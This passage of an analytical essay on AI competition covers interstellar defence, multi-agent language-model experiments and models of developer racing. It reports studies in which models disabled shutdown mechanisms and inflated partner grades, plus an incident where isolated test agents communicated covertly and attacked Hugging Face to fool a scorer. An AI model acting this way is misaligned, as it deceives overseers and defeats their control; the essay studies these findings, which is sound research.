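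Racers may lose more by computing too soon than by burning fuel. As the universe gets colder, a computer should need less energy for each calculation. Sandberg cites an estimate that using resources too early could reduce what can be done with them by a factor of 10^30. On that estimate, the pi calculator would do best to collect matter and wait an extremely long time before calculating most of its digits. If it expected a rival to take the matter first, it might use everything at once. Even a race whose launches used little fuel could then destroy almost all of the value, unless whoever held the matter could keep it safe.

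### Can a settled system be defended?

Sandberg assumes that settlers keep what they claim. One of his reasons is that a defender about to lose could destroy its own resources, so an invader that wanted them would waste what it had put into the invasion. Hanson also expects that conquering even a moderately developed oasis would take more resources than the oasis is worth, though he allows that long-range weapons might destroy one using few resources.

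Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, tests this idea by imagining a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light-years apart. A different civilisation controls each galaxy, and both are at the limits of technology and about equally strong. Millidge, who notes that he is not a physicist, considers lasers, projectiles and invasion fleets.

A laser attack would arrive without warning, since no signal travels faster than the beam. At his figure of 10^35 watts for a whole galaxy's lasers, the combined beam could supply enough energy to blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. But the attacker would see the target as it was 2.5 million years earlier, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit after those five million years, but a habitat could avoid the beam by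 changing course at random.

An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, correctly objects that the beams would spread much more than Millidge supposes, but it overstates the problem. By the standard formula, visible or near-infrared light from a mirror 1,000 kilometres wide would cover a circle about 30 million kilometres in radius at that distance. Hitting a region a few hundred kilometres across would take an array of mirrors roughly as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun, whereas the critique says the array would have to be at least a hundred times wider than that. But even the spread-out beam could destroy an undefended Earth within a day if the whole galaxy fired at it, so fixed targets would remain vulnerable.

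Projectiles can correct their aim as they approach, but they give the defender time to react. One launched from Andromeda at 0.9*c* would arrive more than 250,000 years after the light from its launch. A small sideways push would be enough to make it miss. According to the critique, that push would take a lot of energy, about 10^20 joules for a billion-kilogram projectile one light-hour away. But launching the projectile at 0.9*c* would take about 10^26 joules, so the defender would still use only a millionth as much energy as the attacker. The attacker could use decoys, or projectiles that steer back on course, but these would also have to cross the gap between the galaxies.

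An invasion fleet would have the hardest task. It would have to slow down before arriving, which could take thousands of years and would be visible throughout the target galaxy. It would then face a defender with factories nearby, while its own were millions of light-years away.

Millidge concludes that a prepared defender would have a strong advantage in a war between galaxies. An AI that makes paperclips would get more of them by using its own galaxy than by invading the galaxy of an AI that calculates pi. A spiteful attacker might still fight even if it lost resources by doing so, and a young or careless civilisation might lose nearly everything in a surprise attack.

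Preparing for an attack also makes computing less efficient. The safest civilisation would have no Dyson swarms or other large structures on predictable paths. It would remove the hydrogen from its stars and carry it in billions of moving habitats. Signals between the habitats would take longer, a serious loss for minds that think faster when their parts are close together. The pi calculator would have to choose between computing efficiently in one place and spreading out to survive an attack.

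Defenders have a smaller advantage at short distances. A target 10 light-years away would get at most 13 months' warning of a projectile travelling at 0.9*c*, and about 37 days' warning at 0.99*c*. Millidge thinks that attack and defence would be much more evenly matched between neighbouring stars, or in a galaxy divided between enemies, though defence might keep a small advantage. Early superintelligences from Earth would start under these conditions, so the first few centuries of the race could be violent even if galaxies later became nearly impossible to conquer.

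A colony would also be weaker just after landing than a century later. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, which uses formulas like the one in the galaxy contest, includes a simple model of ground invasions. In that model, growing investment favours first the attacker and then the defender, as described earlier for cyberattacks. If wars between star systems followed the same pattern, settlers would face a dangerous period before their claims were secure, and an agent that arrived second might do best to attack at once.

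Rob Wiblin, who presented Millidge's analysis in a March 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, infers that the universe would probably become a stable patchwork in which each galaxy belongs to whoever settled it first, and that little would go to waste in the long run. The first conclusion fits the analysis better than the second. Strong defences discourage wars after settlement, but they also let whoever arrives first keep a galaxy for billions of years. That gives competitors more reason to burn resources to get there first than they would have if galaxies could be retaken later.

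Strong defences would also favour agents that arrive early over those that arrive late. The pi calculator could keep its galaxy and its values even if the paperclip maker became much stronger. An agent that arrived after everyone else would find every galaxy defended, and waiting would not help it.

### Would the first launches fix values too soon?

The paperclip maker knows its goal before the race begins, but people disagree about what a good future would be, and many would like a long time to think before deciding what to do with a galaxy. Designing a probe that travels close to the speed of light may well be easier than settling that question. If so, people in a race would have to launch before they had an answer, and the probes would carry whatever values their makers had at launch. People would also be using most of their computers to win the race rather than to think.

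Suppose launching now would win half of the reachable stars, while launching after long reflection would win only 5 per cent. If a star used according to hurried values is worth 90 per cent as much as one used according to carefully considered values, launching now achieves 45 per cent of the best possible outcome and waiting achieves 5 per cent. If it is worth only 1 per cent as much, launching now achieves 0.5 per cent and waiting is ten times better. People who think that most of the value depends on getting the details right should therefore be much more willing to lose the race.

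A superintelligence could race to claim a star and decide later what to do with it. Its probe could carry instructions to claim the star, defend it and wait for orders. If the probe travels at 0.99*c* to a star a million light-years away, a radio message sent 10,000 years after the launch will arrive slightly before it. Orders could also arrive long after the probe, as long as it had left the star's resources alone.

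This plan needs a rule about whose orders the probe should obey. A rival might forge a message or capture the planet that sends the real ones. The people at home might also change so much in 10,000 years that the original senders would not have wanted the probe to obey them. The senders must set the rule before launch, so they would still be deciding something important in a hurry. The expansion of the universe will also eventually prevent messages from Earth from reaching the most distant galaxies, so any orders to probes there would have to be sent before then.

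The third AI might be better off in space than it was on Earth. If the first superintelligence had sent out probes at 0.99*c*, and the laboratory's AI launched its own twenty years later at 0.999*c*, the later probes would take the lead after about 2,200 light-years and could claim the stars beyond that point. But the first superintelligence could still stop the laboratory from building or launching them. It could also send its own probes at the highest speed that dust and heat allow, so that later probes could never catch up.

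## What do experiments with present AI systems show?

Researchers can study competition between AI systems by putting today's language models into small contests over food, territory or points. The models play roles assigned in a prompt and usually keep no goal after the run ends. The results are therefore better evidence of how models behave when given conflicting goals than of how a superintelligence with lasting goals of its own would behave.

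### Sharing a lake

GovSim, a simulation from 2024, has several AI agents share a fishery, a pasture or a river. *Theory of Scene* (2026) sets out its rules. The shared pool holds up to 100 units, and in each round every agent privately chooses how much to take. Whatever remains then doubles, up to that limit. The pool collapses if it falls below 5 units, and the game lasts at most 12 rounds. Each agent is told to maximise its own harvest over the long run.

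Five agents can each take 10 units every round, because the 50 units they leave double to 100. If one of them takes 12 every round instead, the next rounds start at 96, 88, 72 and 40 units, and the pool runs out in the fifth. That agent gets at most 60 units, instead of the 120 it would get by taking 10 in each of 12 rounds.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) notes that most groups of models still fail to preserve the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to the models' inability to reason about the long-term consequences of what they took. This is weak support for the fifth premise, that no agreement protects the loser, because a superintelligence would not miscalculate how fast fish breed. It might still overfish if it expected the others to.

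*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets the agents in the fishery make their own rules. Five agents choose their catches, discuss possible rules, write them as short computer programs and vote on them. A rule can punish excessive catches, move resources between agents or expel a member. In the harshest version, fishing alone cannot support all five. The agents readily drafted rules that would have saved the group by removing members, but almost always voted those rules down. They were much more reluctant to sacrifice a weak member than one would expect from the argument about rival superintelligences. But the researchers could change how reluctant the agents were, so the result may be weak evidence about agents with other instructions.

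These experiments usually leave out the head start in the fourth premise. For example, *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) builds each team of three or five agents from a single model, so that differences in ability can't create leaders or exploiters. That is a sensible control, but the third AI's difficulty is that its rivals are stronger and own everything. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* introduces a version closer to the third AI's position, in which one agent has the right to take everything left in the pool.

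### Two agents and no food

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language model agents on a grid where they use up energy and die when it runs out. The prompt listed the possible actions, including sharing energy and killing a neighbour to take its energy, but did not include an instruction to survive. With plenty of food, the agents reproduced and often shared. GPT-4.1 mini agents settled down once they had enough, much like an agent that needs only 10 units out of 100, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

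The researchers then placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. In a second version, they added one sentence telling each agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked when told it was a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |
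| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human writing gives models something like a survival instinct, and that larger models are more aggressive. But in the table, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, which doesn't fit the claim about size. Those two models also always obeyed an order to fetch treasure from beyond a lethal poison zone, so an instruction can override any drive to survive they may have. GPT-4o obeyed in only a third of trials.

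The effect of the added sentence is hard to interpret. The researchers take the drop in GPT-4o's attacks as a sign that its aggression in the original version was genuine. But a language model might also just continue whatever kind of text the prompt resembles, whether a desperate survival story or a game. The researchers don't state the number of trials, and every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, so there may have been only six per model. In that case, a gap as large as GPT-4o's would appear by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

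The experiment is relevant to the first premise, that powerful agents want resources, because it shows that some models will take a rival's resources without being ordered to. It doesn't show that more capable models are more likely to do this. Killing the neighbour extended an agent's life by at most about twenty steps.

### Simulated nuclear crises

A study of simulated crises had much darker results. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and chose what they would actually do, without seeing the other's choice. Their thirty options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

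| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Won, no deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Won, with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a move with a more extreme one, and this took GPT-5.2 to all-out war twice. In both cases, GPT-5.2 had already chosen extreme moves.

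Threats rarely made opponents back down. They de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 moves at the nuclear level, which included alerts and warnings, and after 18 per cent of actual uses of nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest move any model made was a return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices.

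Several of Fearon's explanations for war appeared in the models' reasoning. They bluffed, so their announcements were poor evidence of what they would do. Claude kept its word 84 per cent of the time when little was at stake, but usually went further than it had announced once nuclear weapons were involved. In every game about a shift in power between a rising and a declining state, the models argued for acting before the balance changed. GPT-5.2 mostly held back in games without a deadline but used nuclear weapons in every game with one. In one case, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then struck on the nineteenth, surprising its opponent.

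This is the best experimental support for the fifth premise, but the design pushed the models towards conflict. The prompts cast them as national leaders, one of whom tolerated high risks, and told the rising power that its opportunity might not return. Every game also ended with a winner and a loser, which probably made a lasting compromise less attractive than it would be to rivals who had to live with the result. The wars were simulated and nobody died, so a model that refused to concede may have been imitating the leaders in its training data. Payne also suggests that training might have taught the models to escalate but not to give in.

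Other evidence suggests that the aggression isn't just what the situation demands. Payne cites an earlier comparison in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, and the models' choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the situation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran all his simulations in English, and asks whether the cultural associations of another language could strengthen restraint.

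### What if each side can read the other's strategy?

Payne's models had to guess what their opponents would do. Two programs might do better by reading each other's code, and researchers have tested a simple form of this in the prisoner's dilemma. In one version of the game, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 point.

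Now suppose each player submits a program that can read the other's program before it moves. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a program that cooperates only if the other one works in the same way. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If one player switched to a program that always defects, the other's program would defect too and the player who switched would get 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Theorists call such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

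Reading code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that two programs that ignore each other's code and always defect are also in equilibrium. Unequal deals can be stable too, provided each side gets at least what it could secure without the other's help. In the dispute over metal, the paperclip maker's share could presumably be anything between 0.6 and 0.8, so the two agents would still have to settle on one.

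This proved difficult in practice. In a 2013 tournament, contestants wrote programs that received each other's code, but according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing that code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. Language models can now do some of the analysis. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models wrote programs that examined the opponent's code and adapted to it. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* uses strategies written in ordinary prose instead of code, and a language model interprets them. Two strategies with instructions to cooperate with similar cooperators can identify each other and cooperate.

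These games count against the fifth premise, because they show artificial agents cooperating in a single encounter with no court to enforce a promise. But the organisers guarantee that the strategy each player reveals is the one that will run. Two superintelligences would have no organiser to guarantee this, and the sceptics' main objection to merging goals was that a rival could reveal one program and run another.

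Openness also helps only if the agent that reads the strategy responds well to it. In a 2025 tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 decisions by language models. OpenAI's models cooperated readily and did very badly against hostile opponents, while Google's Gemini exploited cooperative ones. An agent like Gemini would read the other side's strategy to find out whether it could cheat safely.

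### Would one model protect another?

The collusion argument predicts that AIs would side with each other against humans, and researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz have found something that looks like this. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and found that every one sometimes acted to protect another model from shutdown. Kahn (2026) explains in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that a model working for a fictional company had to grade another model or manage the files that contained it. Doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody asked the first model to prevent this, and it was only given company documents showing how the two had worked together before.

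Some models inflated a partner model's grades or disabled the shutdown mechanism. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when it had a good history with its partner. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused the task openly and called the shutdown unethical. Models protected even partners that had been uncooperative, though less often. They also protected themselves more when they knew of another model. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31 per cent of trials with a partner present and in 1 per cent without one.

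The researchers don't know why this happens. In a report by Fortune (2026), they suggest a general aversion to harming other agents, or perhaps "something resembling AI solidarity". A later replication confirmed that models protect partners with a good history more, though its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points. When the AI partner was replaced with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade, four models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI, which favours the explanation of a general aversion to harm.

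If that result holds up, the behaviour is poor evidence that AIs would combine against people. It is still a problem for anyone who wants one AI to check another, because the checker may lie out of misplaced kindness. We can also learn little from it about the paperclip maker and the pi calculator, because the model lost nothing by saving a colleague, whereas the paperclip maker would have less metal if it left a rival alive.

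The wording of the prompts could also explain part of the effect. Kahn mentions Google DeepMind research in which models almost stopped scheming to save themselves once the prompt no longer stressed the importance of their goal. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley work, replies that her team's prompts contained no such language. But the models may still have been imitating familiar stories about loyal machines.

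### Cooperation that nobody planned

The largest known case of cooperation between AI agents happened by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks, many of which were impossible to complete as instructed. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

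Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an inquiry by the research nonprofit METR and Redwood Research. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. A few agents coordinated the work and gave out hundreds of assignments. The agents developed rules for using shared tools, though they sometimes came into conflict, and they began signing their messages after some had impersonated others.

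Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the other agents. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, who was struck by this "rational sacrifice" and by how far the agents put collective efforts above individual goals.

The blogger Sean Goedecke reads the incident differently. He quotes one agent as noting that helping another would not benefit its own task, but that the group might find a method everyone could use. He thinks the agent was looking for a reason why cooperation would serve its own task, which copies of a model wouldn't need if they thought of themselves as one mind. He expects agents like this one to bargain and quarrel much as people do.

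The inquiry supports him in part. Recruiters looked for agents that were close to running out of resources for their tasks, and told at least one that it had no score left to lose. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of passing loses very little by risking that chance. But an agent that wrecks its own task can't use the method it helps to find, so self-interest doesn't explain why any agent made the sacrifice. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack partly because they thought the research would be widely useful and partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain this inclination.

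The evidence is limited, partly because the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part, to read most of the records. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. The agents also knew they were taking a test, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that they were running with reduced safeguards.

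A second case suggests the first was not a one-off. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes roughly 18,000 public posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and pooled answers during a timed research task. The investigators could see the posts but not the agents' reasoning.

In both cases, the agents had little to fight over, since one agent could use a trick for passing a test without leaving less for the next. The third premise, that serving one goal uses up what another needs, therefore mostly did not hold. It did hold in Payne's games, where two copies of Claude with opposing roles used nuclear weapons against each other by the fourth turn. They did this despite running on the same model, so the goals that agents have in a given task may matter more than whether they are copies. A closer test of the argument would let only a few of the 1,200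 agents pass and see whether the rest still helped.

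## Should a single developer try to be first?

The company whose agents attacked Hugging Face was competing with several others to build more powerful AI. If the first superintelligence will determine whose values survive, a company in that position has to decide whether to hurry.

One argument for hurrying is that a single developer holding back does not stop others from building superintelligence. Suppose a developer wants its AI to look after people, and expects its rival's AI to serve a dictator or escape control. If the careful developer slows down, the rival decides how the first superintelligence is built.

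A lead could also give a developer time to make its AI safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses a version of this argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner. In June 2024, he urged the United States to compete fiercely for "a healthy lead", part of which it could then use to make its AI safe. A developer a year ahead could test its system for ten months and still finish first, which a developer one week ahead could not do. Being in front may also bring influence. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it had to be at the cutting edge because advocating for safety would not be enough by itself.

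### What is there to gain?

Let *w* be the developer's chance of winning, *a* the chance that its AI keeps the developer's values, and *b* the chance that the rival's AI would serve those values. The contest is then worth

*w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *b*

to the developer. With *w* = 0.5, *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.2, this comes to 0.35. Suppose the developer can raise *w* to 0.7 by skipping some tests. The value becomes 0.7*a* + 0.06, which is above 0.35 only while *a* stays above about 0.41. A gain of twenty percentage points in the chance of winning is therefore worth a loss of less than nine points in safety.

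The more the rival's AI would do what the developer wants, the less safety the developer can afford to lose.

| Rival's AI serves the developer's values (*b*) | Racing pays only if *a* stays above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |

If *b* is higher than *a*, the developer should hope to lose, but few developers are likely to believe that *b* is higher in their own case. Two rivals that want different things can both be right to prefer their own victory, but if each thinks it is the more careful engineer, at least one of them is wrong.

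The formula also assumes that the first superintelligence determines the whole outcome. Suppose there is an even chance that it doesn't, in which case each developer's AI ends up with half the influence, whichever came first. Racing is then worthwhile only if *a* stays above 0.45. The case for racing is therefore weaker for anyone who doubts that a head start would be decisive.

### What if the rival races too?

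So far we have assumed that the rival keeps to its old pace. Suppose instead that it can also race, and that racing makes either side's AI a tenth less likely to turn out as intended. That lowers *a* from 0.5 to 0.45 and *b* from 0.2 to 0.18.

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | 0.35 | 0.276 |
| **Developer races** | 0.375 | 0.315 |

The developer does better by racing, whatever the rival does. If the rival faces the same numbers, it races too, and *w* returns to 0.5. Each then gets 0.315, less than the 0.35 each would get if neither raced.

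This result depends on how much racing reduces safety. If racing lowered *a* and *b* by 30 per cent instead of 10, racing alone would be worth only 0.305, so neither side would want to start. Even against a rival already racing, holding back would be slightly better (0.248 compared with 0.245). Someone who thinks that racing ruins most of the chance of a good outcome should therefore stay out, even if everyone else races.

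The table also treats racing as a choice made once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Capability grows with the firms' past speeds, safety research raises a threshold, and the danger depends on how far the leading firm's capability exceeds that threshold. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and holding to a slower pace are both equilibria, so a firm that expects its rival to hold back can have good reason to do the same. With less danger, and under a further condition on how the firms discount the future, two firms that both start at the threshold race forever. Faster safety research makes the slower pace easier to sustain, but it doesn't eliminate the racing equilibrium, even when safety advances almost as fast as AI can.

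### How much safety does speed use up?

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), written by two of the triple-risk paper's three authors, addresses this question using a simple model by Joe Carlsmith. In the model, a developer's safety range extends up to the highest level of capability it can handle safely, and its capability frontier is the level it has reached. The developer is safe as long as the frontier stays inside the range. If the frontier is about to leave the range, the developer has to notice and hold back.

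Suppose the frontier is at level 10, the safety range extends to level 12, and superintelligence begins at level 20. Safety research extends the range by one level a month. A developer that also advances one level a month reaches superintelligence after ten months, when the range extends to level 22. A developer that advances two levels a month leaves the safety range after two months and reaches superintelligence after five, when the range extends only to level 17.

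The paper's general point is that a race leaves less time for safety research on the systems at each level of capability. One possible reply is that AI will do more and more of that research. If each new level of AI also doubled the speed of safety research, the fast developer in the example would lose much less. But that developer would have to trust research done by systems it had not had time to check, and some experiments take time however clever the researcher is.

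Aschenbrenner's argument has a related difficulty. If a developer gains four months by skipping tests and then spends four months doing them, it has no lead left. The lead has to come from something else, such as more chips or better ideas, and the developer must then be willing to give up part of it. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would not attack first and that the American government would care about safety once it was ahead. They also point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home.

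### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of the trade-off between speed and safety. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which works as intended with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

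A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. This is a special case of the earlier formula, with *a* equal to the team's own level of safety and *b* equal to the rival's level of safety multiplied by 1 − *e*.

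The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. When µ is large, skipping precautions rarely changes who wins. When µ is close to zero, the teams are about equally capable, and in equilibrium they take no precautions.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A small cut in safety of size ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of letting an equally safe rival win is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss are equal when

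*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent.

Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. To win, the second team would have to be less safe than the leader by slightly more than Δ. If the leader's safety is *s*, the second team gets almost *s* − Δ by winning and *s*(1 − *e*) by letting the leader win. It stops competing when these are equal, which happens at

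*s* = Δ / *e*.

The leader can therefore be only as safe as its lead allows. If it is 0.3 ahead and *e* = 1, it wins with a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster. At *e* = 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6. This partly supports Aschenbrenner, since a longer lead makes the winner safer, but a short lead allows little safety.

The chance of disaster in each case, by the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, is as follows.

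| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower enmity and a larger µ always reduce the danger. Extra teams usually increase it, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

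Surprisingly, the teams are safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is, because a team that knows it is behind or that its rival is close has a reason to take risks. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were close to this situation because nobody knew how hard AI was to build or which method would work. Developers today know much more about their own progress and can test many of their rivals' models, so the safest case in the table probably no longer describes them.

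Whether teams should reveal more to each other depends on the values of *e* and µ. With two teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 2, moving from private to public knowledge raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 1, the same move lowers it from 56 to 42 per cent. OpenAI took a step of this kind in late 2026 by publishing its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who acknowledged that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of trust, but their model leaves out the benefit Pachocki was hoping for, because its teams can't use what they learn to agree on limits.

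The model simplifies in other ways that matter here. Every team has the same enmity towards every other, and no team would prefer a disaster to a rival's win. All the teams choose their safety levels at the same time, and the losers accept the result, though real losers might not.

### Would the losing side attack?

A state that expected a rival to build a superintelligence first would have the same reason to attack early as the pi calculator, which struck before the paperclip maker's new weapons were ready. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that this danger could deter states from seeking sole dominance through AI, because any state that tried would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

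The threat of attack might deter a developer from racing. In the earlier example, racing against a careful rival raised the developer's value from 0.35 to 0.375. If an attack would reduce that value to 0.1, a 9 per cent chance of one is enough to make racing a mistake. The threat is weaker the more a developer fears its rival. A developer that saw no value in its rival's victory would raise its own value from 0.25 to 0.315 by racing, so deterring it would take a 30 per cent chance of attack.

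The threat also has to be believable. A careful state facing a racing rival expects 0.276. If successful sabotage would bring it back to 0.35 and failure would start a war worth 0.1, it should attack only if it is at least 70 per cent confident of success. If it saw the rival's AI rapidly improving itself and expected only 0.15 from waiting, a 20 per cent chance of success would be enough. So attacking becomes more tempting when the rival has the most reason to believe it is about to win.

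Critics doubt both that sabotage would succeed and that states would dare to try it. Rendall and colleagues find it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme. Missiles could destroy data centres, but the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over work that looked harmless. They cite several sources for this doubt, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Leaders might also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late, which would make preventive war less likely but also make the threat of sabotage less credible.

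Rendall and colleagues still take the danger of war seriously, because the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962 and might do so again to prevent a decisive loss. AI is much harder to count than missiles, so each side could overestimate its chances. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China.

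A company cannot ignore these risks just because it has no army. If its data centres looked likely to give one country control of the world, they would become targets. It could hide its progress to avoid an attack, but its rivals might then assume that it was further ahead than it was.

### Is anyone else in the race?

The triple-risk paper describes three dangers. The first is losing the race, since at most one side can win, the second is war, and the third is that the winner loses control of its own AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that officials who think defeat unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control. A developer that gave *b* a value of zero would reason the same way and, by the earlier figures, would race even with almost a two-in-three risk that its own AI failed to keep its values.

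It therefore matters whether the rival is really racing. Rendall and colleagues think that China, at least in public, neither talks nor acts as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people associated with the United States created the story of a Chinese race almost entirely themselves. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that stand to benefit. The United States has also acted inconsistently, allowing exports of powerful Nvidia H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

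Public behaviour is weak evidence about a secret programme, but a developer can lose by misjudging its rival in either direction. In the table above, a developer that wrongly assumes its rival is careful gets 0.276 when it could have had 0.315. If it wrongly assumes that its rival is racing, it may start the race itself, and then both get 0.315 when they could have had 0.35. The two losses are about equal, so the developer should act on whichever assumption seems more likely. The evidence about China is also of little use for judging a race between two American companies, which compete openly.

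A developer can improve its prospects by making its rival's AI safer. If it shares a method that raises *b* from 0.2 to 0.3, it gains 0.05 even if its own chance of winning stays at 0.5. That is twice what it gained by racing alone. Rendall and colleagues mention a Cold War precedent, in which the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing helps most when the rival wants a decent future and lacks only the technique. It could do harm if the rival would use an obedient superintelligence to oppress everyone else, a kind of enmity that Armstrong and colleagues left out. A method that makes AI more reliable may also make it more useful, and so speed up the rival.

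### What have the developers promised?

OpenAI's charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter leaves the details to individual agreements, but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

This fits the formula, because a rival that shares OpenAI's values and takes care has a *b* close to OpenAI's own *a*. OpenAI would therefore gain little by beating it. Withdrawing would also leave the rival with one fewer competitor, which usually makes the winner safer in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. The weakness is that OpenAI decides which rivals qualify. The clause also doesn't cover careless or hostile rivals, which are the ones the argument for racing is about.

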